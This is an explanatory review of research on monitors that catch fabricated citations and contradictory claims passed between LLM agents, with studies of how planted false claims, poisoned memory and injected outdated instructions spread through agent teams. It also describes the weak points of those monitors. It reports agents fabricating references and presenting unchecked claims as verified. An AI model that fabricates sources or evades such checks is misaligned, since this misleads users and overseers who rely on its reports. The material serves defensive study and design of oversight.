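# Automated detection of fabricated citations and contradictions in messages between language model agents

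## What counts as a fabricated citation or a contradiction between agents?

A language model agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Many systems run several agents as a team, and the agents pass each other claims and references in ordinary prose. Some of these are false. An agent may cite a paper that does not exist, or two agents may give different figures for the same quantity. The agent that reads their messages often cannot tell how the other agents arrived at what they wrote. Automated detection uses a monitor, a program that runs outside the agents, reads their messages, and flags, annotates or stops some of them.

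Anyone who builds or grades a monitor first has to decide what it should flag, and people use "fabricated" and "contradictory" too loosely to settle that. They call a citation fabricated when the paper doesn't exist, but also when the paper is real and the year is wrong. They call two numbers contradictory just because they differ.

### How a team of agents divides its work

In the usual arrangement, a lead agent splits the user's question into tasks and gives each one to a worker, which reports back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial version. The lead makes a plan and saves it to a memory store, because the software cuts off the lead's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then starts the workers and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits to the task. The workers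 search separately and return their findings. Once the lead has enough material, another agent reads the documents and the report to decide where the citations belong.

Here, a message is any text that one agent passes to another. Most messages are worker reports, but Anthropic also lets workers save long outputs as files and send the lead only a pointer, so that less gets lost in retelling. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, has an experimental team mode in which agents share a task list and write to each other directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that each agent has a mailbox file and that the software removes any entry with the wrong format, but this check doesn't catch a false number in a correctly formatted entry.

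Tool results, such as the text of a web page, come from software, not from an agent. The worker sees them, but the lead generally sees only what the worker wrote about them. In one set-up tested in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the lead could not open the source documents at all. Claims are hard to trace even when the lead has more access. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that current research agents leave no record that would let a program work out which passage led to which claim.

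### An invented example

In an invented example, a user asks a team of agents to summarise the evidence on a new blood-pressure drug. The lead agent gives two workers overlapping tasks, and both find the same trial.

Worker A writes that the trial enrolled 412 patients and cites a journal article by authors, title, year and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. Worker B writes that the trial enrolled 214 patients and gives a web address. The lead passes both reports to a writing agent. No agent compares the two numbers, and the writing agent puts 412 into the draft with Worker A's reference.

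### Faults in a citation

If the article never existed, Worker A's reference is a fabricated citation in the strict sense. Such references seldom look odd. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated references in which each part looked correct on its own. Models paired a title with a plausible journal or conference that had never published it, or recombined surnames from the right research area into an author list that matched no paper.

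A citation may also give the wrong details for a real article. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of the reference lists in survey papers about AI, found 41 real works with a faulty identifier. In 30 of these, the identifier led to a different work, so a DOI that resolves proves little until a program has compared its record with the cited title and authors. Two of the 41 had codes that the publisher displays as DOIs but that nobody registered, so a failure to resolve doesn't prove that a citation was fabricated. A wrong author name may not be the writer's mistake either. One reference credited a feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", apparently because automatic harvesting had picked up the illustrator's name.

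*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,526 references for testing citation checkers. It has separate labels for swapped authors, a wrong venue and a real DOI attached to the wrong record. This is useful because conferences have not agreed on whether wrong details make a citation fabricated.

A web address may be dead because it was fabricated or because a real page has disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classify a dead link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it holds none. Of the addresses that one OpenAI research agent cited, 10.1% failed to load, but only 3.5% had no archived copy, so treating every dead link as fabricated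 would have nearly tripled the count. The rule misclassifies a real page as hallucinated if the page disappeared before it was archived.

A citation can pass all of these checks even though the source does not say what the message claims. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort such errors by how the claim departs from the source. Some are obvious, such as changing 30% of participants to 50%, or an effect to no effect. Others take closer reading to find, such as extending a finding about Twitter to all social media, or citing a source that supports half of a sentence and does not address the rest. Liu and colleagues built their collection largely by deliberately distorting correct citations, so it does not show how often each error occurs in practice. People made such errors long before language models existed. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals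 which estimated that 25.4% of references misreported their source, in large or small ways.

The last fault is that an agent presents something as checked when it did not check it, and the text of the message may not show this. Worker A may have copied both the figure and the reference from a search result without opening the article. This is a fault even if the article gives 412, as it may well do.

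This needs some care in a team, because the writing agent never opened the article either. It relied on Worker A, as delegation normally requires. The fault belongs to the agent that introduced the citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) assign responsibility on a similar principle. They judge each agent only against the text it received, so they don't blame an agent that faithfully repeats a worker's error. They do blame an agent that invents something, relies on input that had no citation, or drops any of the citations in its input.

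An existence check is a program that looks up a reference in bibliographic databases, or requests a web address and checks the response. It can confirm or rule out some of these faults but not others.

| Fault | In the drug-trial example | Can an existence check settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | No journal published the article that Worker A cites | Usually, where the databases cover the journal |
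| Real source, wrong details | The article is real, but the DOI belongs to another paper | Yes, if the program compares the whole record |
| Stale link | Worker B's page was online last year and now returns an error | Mostly, with the help of a web archive |
| The source does not support the claim | The article gives 412 as the number of people screened | No |
| The agent never opened the source | Worker A took 412 from a search result | No |

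### Contradictions and what resembles them

Two or more claims contradict each other when they cannot all be true of the same thing at the same time. "Enrolled 412" and "enrolled 214" may both be true of one trial. The US registry of clinical trials has a field named Enrollment, which *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies* defines as either the target number of participants or the actual total. A trial that planned for 412 patients and stopped at 214 would have both figures in that field of its record, at different dates. The registry also counts people as enrolled if they gave informed consent to take part, but not if the researchers only screened them, unless the trial's protocol provides otherwise. A worker that drops the word "planned" or "screened" makes two true statements appear to conflict.

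*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) treats a conflict between two statements as an update if each was true at some point, and as an error if one was never true. The same distinction applies when an agent overwrites an entry in shared memory. A change from 412 to 214 could record the end of recruitment or correct a misreading. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) separates these two cases and adds a third, in which both entries stay valid in different contexts.

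Differences of scope are harder to see because the words that would reveal them are often missing from the claim. Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, give the example of a threshold for deciding whether bacteria are susceptible to the antibiotic colistin. According to one claim, the threshold works correctly in Greek intensive care units; according to another, it misclassifies 30% of the resistant samples in a Thai study. A program that compares only the two sentences would report a contradiction, even though the bacterial strains and laboratory methods differed. Reported elevations of Dakar, an example in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), may differ simply because people measured at different spots in the city.

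This line is hard to draw consistently, even with the source abstracts at hand. Hossain and colleagues had a language model label their pairs of claims, and a model from another family agreed with it on 64% of the labels. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Whether two reported estimates or opinions contradict each other depends on whom they are attributed to. Suppose one analysis estimates that the drug lowers blood pressure by 9 points and another estimates 11. Two messages that attribute each estimate to its analysis are both true. Without the attribution, the messages contradict each other, because one states that the drug lowers blood pressure by 9 points and the other states 11. Similarly, a message that the lead investigator called the drug safe does not contradict a message that a regulator called its safety unproven. A monitor therefore has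 to store the source and date of an estimate or opinion as part of the claim.

How much of the disagreement between sources is plain error? Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had expert annotators read the top search results for 458 queries. The results differed in substance for 297 of them:

- For 115 queries the answers were compatible, in that one person could reasonably accept all of them.
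- Another 115 came down to opposing opinions or research findings.
- Outdated pages explained 62.
- In 5 a source was simply wrong.

These proportions do not apply to agents. Cattan and colleagues picked queries likely to produce disagreement, and search engines rank unreliable pages lower, but no similar filter applies to what a worker writes to a lead. They also treat outdated information as a true conflict, since the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage today cannot be both 35 and 38. Under the definition above, an outdated figure is a contradiction only when an agent presents it as current.

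They observed that, for a question about when Toyota first came, the short extracts in the search results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to contradict each other. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A worker's report is often about as compressed as a search extract, so a monitor that reads only the report can lack the same context.

### Four measures of accuracy

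A checker can miss an error or flag something correct. In a hypothetical example, a program examines 1,000 references from agent messages, 40 of which are fabricated.

| | Fabricated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the program flags, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags, which is 48 of 960, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error, which is 36 of 84, or 43%. The base rate is the share of all items that are wrong, which is 40 of 1,000, or 4%.

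People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. In the table, only 5% of the genuine references are flagged, yet more than half of the flags are mistaken. Both figures count the same 48 references, but the first divides them by the number of genuine references and the second by the number of flags. Kim and colleagues compare checkers mainly on recall (which they call the "detection rate") and the false positive rate, because neither depends on the base rate, whereas precision drops as errors become rarer.

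Scores also depend on how evaluators count abstentions, the cases where a program returns "undecided" instead of a verdict. Kim and colleagues' own checker has a recall of 82% if undecided references count as genuine. If those references are excluded, its recall rises to 99%, but that figure covers only the 86% of entries that received a verdict.

For contradictions, the item is a pair or larger group of claims. If a monitor flags 412 and 214 as contradictory, the flag is correct if both workers meant the final count. It is a false positive if Worker A meant the target, even though the messages are worded the same way in both cases.

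## What happens to a false claim once other agents have read it?

In the drug-trial example, the writing agent put 412 into the draft because Worker A had reported it. If the number is wrong, a later agent might correct it, or repeat it and build on it. Experiments have produced both outcomes. When models make random errors on well-known subjects, other agents tend to correct more errors than they introduce. But a false claim can spread through most of the team if it fits the task and no agent can easily check it.

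### Errors corrected and correct answers lost

In the simplest test, two agents answer the same question separately, then each reads the other's reasoning and answers again. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, ran this test on 266 multiple-choice questions with two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. They counted how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

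| Subject | Phi-3 corrected | Phi-3 lost | Gemma-2 corrected | Gemma-2 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Networking | 11 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Phi-3 gained most in cybersecurity, where it had initially answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% for Gemma-2. In networking, Gemma-2 was the stronger model, and it did slightly worse after reading Phi-3's reasoning. Adding a third model to make the final choice didn't help there, because it corrected 7 of Gemma-2's original answers but replaced 9 right answers with wrong ones. A strong agent starts with few errors and many right answers, so reading a weaker agent's reasoning can easily introduce more errors than it corrects.

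In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what in a message makes an agent change its answer. They stored each agent's first answer and reasoning, then showed them to a second agent in different forms. The table gives their results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical exam questions. It covers only pairs in which one agent's first answer was right and the other's was wrong.

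| What the second agent received | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a chance to reconsider | 7% | 98% |
| The other agent's answer | 39% | 80% |
| The other agent's answer and reasoning | 80% | 42% |
| The same, with stricter instructions to check it | 57% | 67% |

The Qwen agent was scored on how often it corrected a wrong answer when its colleague was right, and how often it kept a right answer when its colleague was wrong. An agent that always copied its colleague, or one that never changed its answer, would score 100% on one measure and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%. The Qwen agent averaged 59% when it saw only the colleague's answer and 61% when it also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made it much more likely to switch, but hardly any better at telling when it should. With stricter instructions to check the message, it kept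 more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones.

Overall accuracy can hide most of the effect of reading other agents' reasoning. In 720 exchanges on questions that at least one of three agents had got wrong, reading the full reasoning led to 86 right answers that agents would have missed by reconsidering without it and 75 wrong answers they would have avoided, a net gain of 11 right answers.

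When both agents started with wrong answers, reading the other's reasoning led an agent to the right answer in at most 1.4% of cases on any of the four question sets. Agents reached the right answer more often by reconsidering alone. If two agents share an error, more discussion between them is unlikely to remove it.

### A falling error score in a chain of agents

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but agents mostly send each other prose. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version.

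In the three-agent chains, the average "hallucination score", on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

What the fall means depends on how the score works. A program first splits each answer into single claims and compares each claim with a list of reference facts about the topic. It does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and takes the similarity *s* to the closest fact. It also measures how much the claim resembles known patterns of error, *p*. The claim's reference score is then

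(1 − s + λp) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the error patterns count. An LLM judge, a language model asked to give a verdict on a text, separately estimates how likely each claim is to be false or unsupported. The program averages both scores over all the claims in the answer and combines them:

w × reference score + (1 − w) × judge's score

The weight *w* rises when the claims match the reference list closely and evenly.

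A true claim that isn't on the list therefore gets a bad reference score, and a false claim can get a good one if its wording is close to a listed fact. For example, many embeddings would place "the trial enrolled 214 patients" close to "the trial enrolled 412 patients" because the wording is almost the same. The close match would also raise *w*, which gives the judge's verdict less weight when it matters most. An agent can also lower its score by cutting details that aren't on the list.

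Jamshidi and colleagues traced claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35% of them, softened 19% and deleted 11%. Another 21% stayed false and 7% got worse. Almost 4% had been true until the next agent distorted or removed them. The three-agent chain had a lower error score than a single model with access to retrieved documents (0.272 against 0.352), but also lower accuracy (0.769 against 0.815).

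The choice of models also explains part of the fall. The averages for each model and each position match exactly if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the last agent may have scored better partly because it was a different model. A separate comparison varied the order. In the two orders that put GPT-5.3 last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.42 it scored when it wrote first. This suggests that a little over half of the fall came from revision. Accuracy in those two orders was 0.789 and 0.791, so the loss of accuracy in the main runs may have come more from LLaMA than from passing text along.

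### Planted errors in a group of six

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a companion paper on false consensus, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In each round, every agent read its neighbours' latest answers and answered again. Without interference, the share of false claims stayed at about 0.6%.

The share grew once Jamshidi introduced falsehoods on purpose. With one compromised agent, it rose from 8.2% in the first round to 14.6% in the fifth. With two compromised agents that made matching false claims, it rose from 7.1% to 11.2%. It rose most, from 8.9% to 16.4%, when Jamshidi biased the claim-checking program to accept false claims.

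The effect of an attack also depended on how the agents were connected. The overall error rate grew by a factor of 1.18 in a ring, where each agent reads only its neighbours, 1.37 when every agent read every other, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents linked the rest. Longer discussions also lowered accuracy. Without a defence, the team's accuracy was 86% after one round, 81% after five and 76% after ten, compared with 79% for a single agent.

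The direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size, because some of the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists the error rate without interference as 1.8% rather than 0.6%. Another gives a growth factor of 1.28 for the single compromised agent, but the round-by-round figures imply 1.78.

Jamshidi also tested a defence that gives less weight to agents with many false claims, checks claims against outside evidence and temporarily removes the worst agents. It reduced the error rate from 11.8% to 7.2%, and checking claims was the most useful part by itself. But when Jamshidi randomly disturbed 30% of the checker's verdicts, the error rate was 11.9%, about the same as with no defence.

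### A model of how one claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through a team. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states it or relies on it, and they write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent *i* has adopted it at round *t*. Their model, borrowed from the study of epidemics, gives the probability for the next round:

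sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

- The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round, so the first term covers agents that already held the claim and keep it.
- The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is the chance that the agent has not adopted the claim yet.
- The value aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages, and 0 otherwise.
- The transmission rate β is the chance that reading the claim from one colleague leads the agent to adopt it.
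- The product ∏ⱼ runs over all the agents that *i* reads and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation reduces to a simple condition. The claim spreads if

β × ρ > δ

ρ is the spectral radius of the network, the largest eigenvalue, by absolute value, of the table of aᵢⱼ values. It measures how strongly messages circulate through the team and return. In words, transmission times connectivity must exceed correction.

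In a team of one lead and three workers who exchange messages only with the lead, ρ is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08 to runs of such a team. The claim spreads because βρ is about 0.73, far above δ. To stop it from spreading at the start, agents would have to drop it in almost three out of four rounds.

A false claim spreads further when the lead starts with it than when a worker does. If the lead starts with it, each worker adopts it in the first round with probability 0.42 and the lead keeps it with probability 0.92. On average, 55% of the team holds the claim after the first round and 68% after the second. If one worker starts with it, the figures are 34% and 46%, because the claim has to pass through the lead before it can reach the other workers.

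The gap was wider in practice. In two common software frameworks for agent teams, a claim planted with the lead reached every agent, while one planted with a worker had an infection rate of 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. A model with the same β for every link can't reproduce this gap if leads adopt workers' claims less readily than workers adopt leads' claims.

The condition does not work for one-way chains. No message in a chain returns to its sender, so ρ is 0 and the condition predicts no early growth. But in a test of a five-agent chain, 92% of the agents ended up with the tracked text, because each passed it to the next. The tracked text was a random, meaningless codeword, so the test shows that the equation can describe copying, but not that it describes how agents come to accept a false claim.

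To test meaningful content, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice into the first agent's instructions in six frameworks. Every agent ended up relying on it in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth. Some of these teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer didn't reliably stop the spread.

### Why the results differ

Agents are meant to follow their instructions, which gave the notice an advantage over an ordinary error. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim into a message, it rarely reached the final output in most settings, but it usually did when they worded it to look like a normal part of the work. How convincing a falsehood looks in context therefore explains some of the difference between studies.

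It probably matters more whether the reading agent has any other way to know the answer. In the quiz experiments, the questions covered textbook knowledge, and every agent had worked out its own answer before reading anyone else's. The outdated notice concerned the team's own data source, which no agent could have known about from training. Delegated research is closer to the second case. A lead agent that reads "412 patients" has no earlier answer to compare it with. Sometimes it can't open the source documents either, and a worker's report may already have dropped facts that contradict each other. The correction rates from quiz questions therefore likely overstate how often such teams would correct a false claim.

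Studies also differ in what they measure. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, and that average can fall even while particular errors survive every handover. Xie and colleagues tracked where a single claim ended up, which is the kind of result needed by a user who relies on the enrolment figure.

None of these experiments followed a fabricated citation from agent to agent. Fabricated references seldom look odd, so they would probably spread more like the outdated notice than like a wrong quiz answer.

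### Stopping a claim between agents

Xie and colleagues built a monitor that handles each message before the next agent receives it. It splits the message into claims and keeps a claim record, a stored list of claims with their senders, times and links to other claims. The record separates confirmed claims from unverified ones. The monitor then works in four steps:

1. It compares each new claim with the confirmed ones, using a small model trained to decide whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Supported claims pass, contradicted claims don't, and the rest count as uncertain.
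2. A policy decides which uncertain claims to verify. The lightest policy verifies none and forwards them with a warning. A middle policy verifies those from influential agents, such as a lead that combines reports, and the strictest verifies all of them.
3. To verify a claim, the monitor retrieves outside evidence and asks a language model for a verdict. Claims that remain unresolved keep their warning and stay out of the confirmed part of the record.
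4. If a message contains a contradicted or refuted claim, the monitor blocks it and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the rejected claim so that the work can continue.

Averaged over three frameworks and three ways of inserting a false claim, 89% of runs ended clean (without the claim) under the lightest policy, 93% under the middle one and 94% under the strictest. The strictest policy used about 58,000 tokens for each clean and usable result, while the lightest used 21,000. When agents were asked to review their own messages before sending them, only 32% of runs stayed clean. A rival monitor that replaced whole suspicious messages kept 79% of runs clean, but only 11% were both clean and usable, and removing single claims left much more of the work intact.

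These figures come from favourable conditions, since the researchers built the knowledge base that the monitor used. Even so, the strictest policy let the false claim through in 23% of runs in the hardest combination of framework and attack. The lightest policy can also miss contradictions between unconfirmed claims, because it compares new claims only with confirmed ones. If neither enrolment figure had been confirmed, 412 and 214 would both go through with a warning.

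The researchers then removed parts of the strictest version to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the monitor | Runs that ended without the false claim |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 2.2% |
| Screens and verifies claims, but doesn't block or return messages | 3.1% |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% |
| Doesn't split messages into claims | 40.0% |

The last figure varied widely between runs, but blocking had a clear effect. Without it, the next agent still received the message unchanged, even when the monitor had found an error. The monitor then used almost five times as many tokens as a team with no monitor, but stopped the claim from spreading only slightly more often.

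## How does a monitor read the messages between agents?

A monitor that can't block messages does little to stop a false claim, so a monitor's position and powers matter as well as the quality of its checks.

### One message, step by step

In the drug-trial example, Worker A finishes its task and sends its report to the lead. The monitor intercepts the report before the lead receives it and stores the text with the sender, the recipient and the time.

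Next, the monitor extracts the citations and claims. DOIs and web addresses have fixed formats, so a simple pattern search finds them. Extracting claims usually requires a language model. The sentence "It enrolled 412 patients and lowered blood pressure by 9 points" contains two claims, and the monitor can't check either one until it has replaced "it" with the name of the trial. If the original text said "planned to enrol 412" and the monitor kept only "enrolled 412", this extraction error would later lead it to report a false contradiction.

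The monitor then enters each claim in the claim record. Once both workers and the writing agent have sent their messages, the record might hold these entries:

| No. | Sender and time | Claim | Evidence given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker A, 10:02 | The trial enrolled 412 patients (planned or final count not stated) | Journal article with DOI | DOI matches the article; content not checked; possible conflict with 2 |
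| 2 | Worker B, 10:05 | The trial enrolled 214 patients (planned or final count not stated) | Web address | Page loads; content not checked; possible conflict with 1 |
| 3 | Writing agent, 10:09 | The trial enrolled 412 patients | Worker A's reference | Copy of 1 |

The link between entries 1 and 3 matters because 412 would otherwise seem to have two sources and 214 only one. The monitor also has to recognize that both workers refer to the same trial, which Worker A identified by an article and Worker B by a web page.

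Some records also grade the sources. *Isnād–Rijāl Framework* (Raja, 2026) borrows this idea from hadith studies, in which scholars judge a report by the people who passed it on. Its software traces claims through a team and keeps a register of grades. In its example, a set of documents is graded "reliable" and a language model "acceptable". These grades can help the monitor decide what to check first, but a sender graded "reliable" can still be wrong about a number such as 412.

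Checks differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to run the cheap ones first. The Python package citefact first checks that each citation has a bibliography entry and a source document, then that each direct quotation appears in its source. These checks are free and need no language model. A language model then judges whether the source supports the claim, which costs a few cents per source. CiteVerify, a checker from FirstPrinciples, also looks for the source before checking whether it supports the claim, and can search for a replacement if it doesn't.

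A monitor can also reduce its work by reusing verdicts. According to the news site The Decoder, the citation checker CiteAudit compares each reference with those it has already verified and skips the repeats. This is useful for a team of agents because the same reference may appear in several messages. Once the monitor has verified that an article exists, it can reuse that verdict whenever an agent cites the article, but it must check separately whether the article supports each new claim. Reusing a verdict also repeats any mistake in it.

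Each check ends in a verdict: the item passes, fails or stays undecided. The monitor then has four possible responses:

- It passes the message on unchanged.
- It annotates the message, for example with "no database lists this article".
- It holds the message and asks the sender to correct it.
- It sends the case to a person, which makes sense when the checks can't settle a claim and a mistake would be costly.

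The monitor should probably send the lead a note about the two enrolment figures, because the lead can ask each worker which count it meant. Holding the messages would stop the work even though both figures may be true.

Worker A's report contradicted nothing when it arrived at 10:02. The conflict appeared only when Worker B's report arrived, and by then the lead had already read 412. A monitor that looks for contradictions therefore has to be able to add a warning to a message it has already delivered, and perhaps to have later work undone.

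### Where the monitor can sit

Agents in a team generally can't see each other's reasoning. In the teams studied in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents could pass information to each other only through messages or files in a shared folder. A monitor that reads only the messages would miss a false figure in a file, even if a message pointed to that file.

| Position | Delay and cost | Power to stop an error |
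|---|---|---|
| In the message path | Every message waits for its checks | Can stop a message before anyone reads it |
| On shared memory | Only reading or writing an entry waits | Can keep a false entry out, but misses direct messages |
| On logs afterwards | The agents don't wait, and checks can run in batches | Can only warn about or correct what agents have already read |

The delay depends mostly on whether a check needs a language model. If checking each handover takes eight seconds, a chain of five agents with four handovers takes 32 seconds longer. That may be acceptable for a research report that takes many minutes, but not for a customer waiting in a chat. A sensible compromise is to run quick checks in the message path and slow ones on the logs, but move the slow checks into the path for claims that many later steps depend on.

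### InsAIts, a commercial monitor

InsAIts, a commercial package with a free core, is advertised as detecting both fabricated citations and contradictions between agents. It combines two of these positions. When it monitors Claude Code, it runs before and after each tool call, with a stated response time below 1.5 seconds, and can block a call before the tool runs. A second program reads the session's log every 10 seconds to find tool calls by subagents (Claude Code's name for workers), so another agent may already have used the result of a call before the program finds it.

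The documentation gives an example of each kind of detection. In the first, one agent gives a project's cost as 1,000 dollars, another gives 5,000, and the package reports a contradiction. In the second, a message cites a paper dated 2030 at an address containing "fake-journal". Both are easy cases because the faults are visible in the text. All detection runs on the user's computer, and the documentation describes no lookup in a bibliographic database. Without such a lookup, the package could hardly recognise a fabricated reference with a plausible title, journal and year.

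InsAIts responds to a fault according to its severity. It rates contradictions between agents as critical and fabricated citations as high. By default, it quarantines a message with a critical fault and refers it to a person for a decision. For a high-rated fault, it uses a backup agent or delivers the message with a warning. With these settings, it might quarantine a message because of a mismatch between 412 and 214 but deliver a fabricated reference with a warning.

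A monitor has to distinguish what an agent claims from what it has read. The release notes describe false alarms from several detectors that searched for suspicious phrases in everything a tool returned, including files an agent had merely opened. These detectors flagged the package's own source code because it contains those phrases.

InsAIts reports 30 detectors and more than 2,500 software tests, but such tests show only that the code behaves as its developers intended. Neither the website nor the package documentation gives a recall, precision or false positive rate for either kind of detection. The audit log stores hashes, which are short codes computed from the content, instead of the content. Hashes can reveal that someone has altered the log, but nobody can recover Worker A's claims from them, so a record of the claims must be stored separately. After a 14-day trial, the package still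 detects faults, but it sends corrections to the agents only for paying users.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

Some monitors learn what a team normally does and flag whatever differs from it, without examining claims. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. It then trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on normal runs of the application. The network learns to reconstruct normal runs well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a run is unusual.

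One version of the detector uses measurements such as duration and the number of tokens. A second uses embeddings of what the agents wrote, and a third combines both. For each application, Solomon and colleagues simulated over 2,000 normal runs and tested the detectors on 200 runs, half of which contained a failure. The table shows two of the five kinds of failure. In the "poisoned memory" runs, the researchers planted false information in the database the agents consulted.

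| Method | Hallucination: recall | Hallucination: false positives | Poisoned memory: recall | Poisoned memory: false positives | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 64% | 13% | 80% | 75% | under 0.01 |
| Text only | 63% | 20% | 71% | 28% | 0.01–0.03 |
| Combined | 65% | 12% | 61% | 65% | 0.02–0.03 |
| LLM judge | 21% | 6% | 89% | 30% | 6–8 |
| Repeating each task five times and comparing | 84% | 47% | not tested | not tested | 24 |

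The combined detector's clearest advantage is speed, since it decides in a few hundredths of a second and would hardly delay messages. It also found three times as many hallucinations as the LLM judge, with about twice the false alarm rate. But the agents and the judge used OpenAI models from 2024, so a current judge might do much better.

The hallucination test also favoured the detector, because Solomon and colleagues built that application specifically to show how a hallucination affects measurements such as run time. A worker that copies a wrong number from a search result may take no longer than usual. The poisoned memory test is closer to the case of a false claim passed between agents, and in that test the combined detector flagged a larger share of normal runs than of poisoned ones.

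Failures were also far more common in the test than they are likely to be in practice. If only 4% of runs contained a hallucination, fewer than one in five flags would be correct at a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 12%. Each flag covers a whole run, so language models must then read the log to identify the kind of failure and the agent that caused it. According to Solomon and colleagues, this second stage removes about 60% of the false alarms on average. The detector also needs retraining after some changes to an application, such as replacing a tool.

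Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, look for unusual agents within a single discussion. They represent the discussion as a graph that grows with each round. Every agent in every round is a node, described by an embedding of its answer, and a link runs from each answer to the agents that read it in the next round. A neural network compresses the graph and reconstructs both the answers and the links. Its training reduces the error

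α × (error in the answers) + (1 − α) × (error in the links)

where α sets how much the answers count, along with a further term that limits how much detail the compressed version keeps. GUARDIAN then removes the agent with the highest reconstruction error, and the remaining agents continue. It needs no labelled examples, because it learns from the earlier rounds of the same discussion.

Most tests used four agents and 100 questions from each of four collections. The table shows the share of correct final answers with GPT-4o when one agent was told to argue for a wrong answer.

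| Method | General knowledge | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.2% | 45.2% |
| DyLAN, which selects agents and stops when they agree | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% |
| Challenger: each agent questions the messages it receives | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Inspector: a separate agent reviews the messages | 38.6% | 44.7% |

GUARDIAN did much better than plain debate but only one or two points better than DyLAN, which has no error detector. Most of the gain over plain debate may therefore come from using fewer agents and stopping early. In a test without planted errors, GUARDIAN's accuracy in mathematics with GPT-3.5 fell from 55% with three agents to 46% with seven.

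Zhou and colleagues report detection rates from 66.9% to 94.7%. These rates are closer to precision than recall, because the paper's metric scores each round by whether the removed agent was at fault, and gives early rounds more weight. The rates also depend on how many agents are wrong to begin with, since removing almost any agent counts as a success if most are wrong. In the tests without planted errors, the rate was 92% on a set of fact-checking questions, where the team's final answers were right only 35% of the time, and 67% on biographies, where the team scored 96%.

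An unusual pattern is therefore weak evidence about whether a claim is true. If three agents repeat an enrolment figure of 412 and a fourth opens the registry and finds 214, the fourth is unusual, and GUARDIAN might remove it. A worker that reads the full article may also take longer and use more tokens than one that copies a search result. A report with a false figure can also have the same length, timing and wording as a correct one. GUARDIAN's agents all had the same role and answered the same question, so a different answer at least meant disagreement. In delegated research, workers have different tasks, so their reports should differ. Pattern detectors seem better suited to choosing which messages should get a compute-intensive content check than to deciding which ones to block.

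Risk can even be estimated before any agent has written a word. HalluProp, the method of Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, uses only the user's question, the agents' role descriptions and the plan of who reads whom. It estimates the chance π that each agent will make an error by itself and the chance *t* that an error will pass along each link. The total risk *h* for agent *i* is

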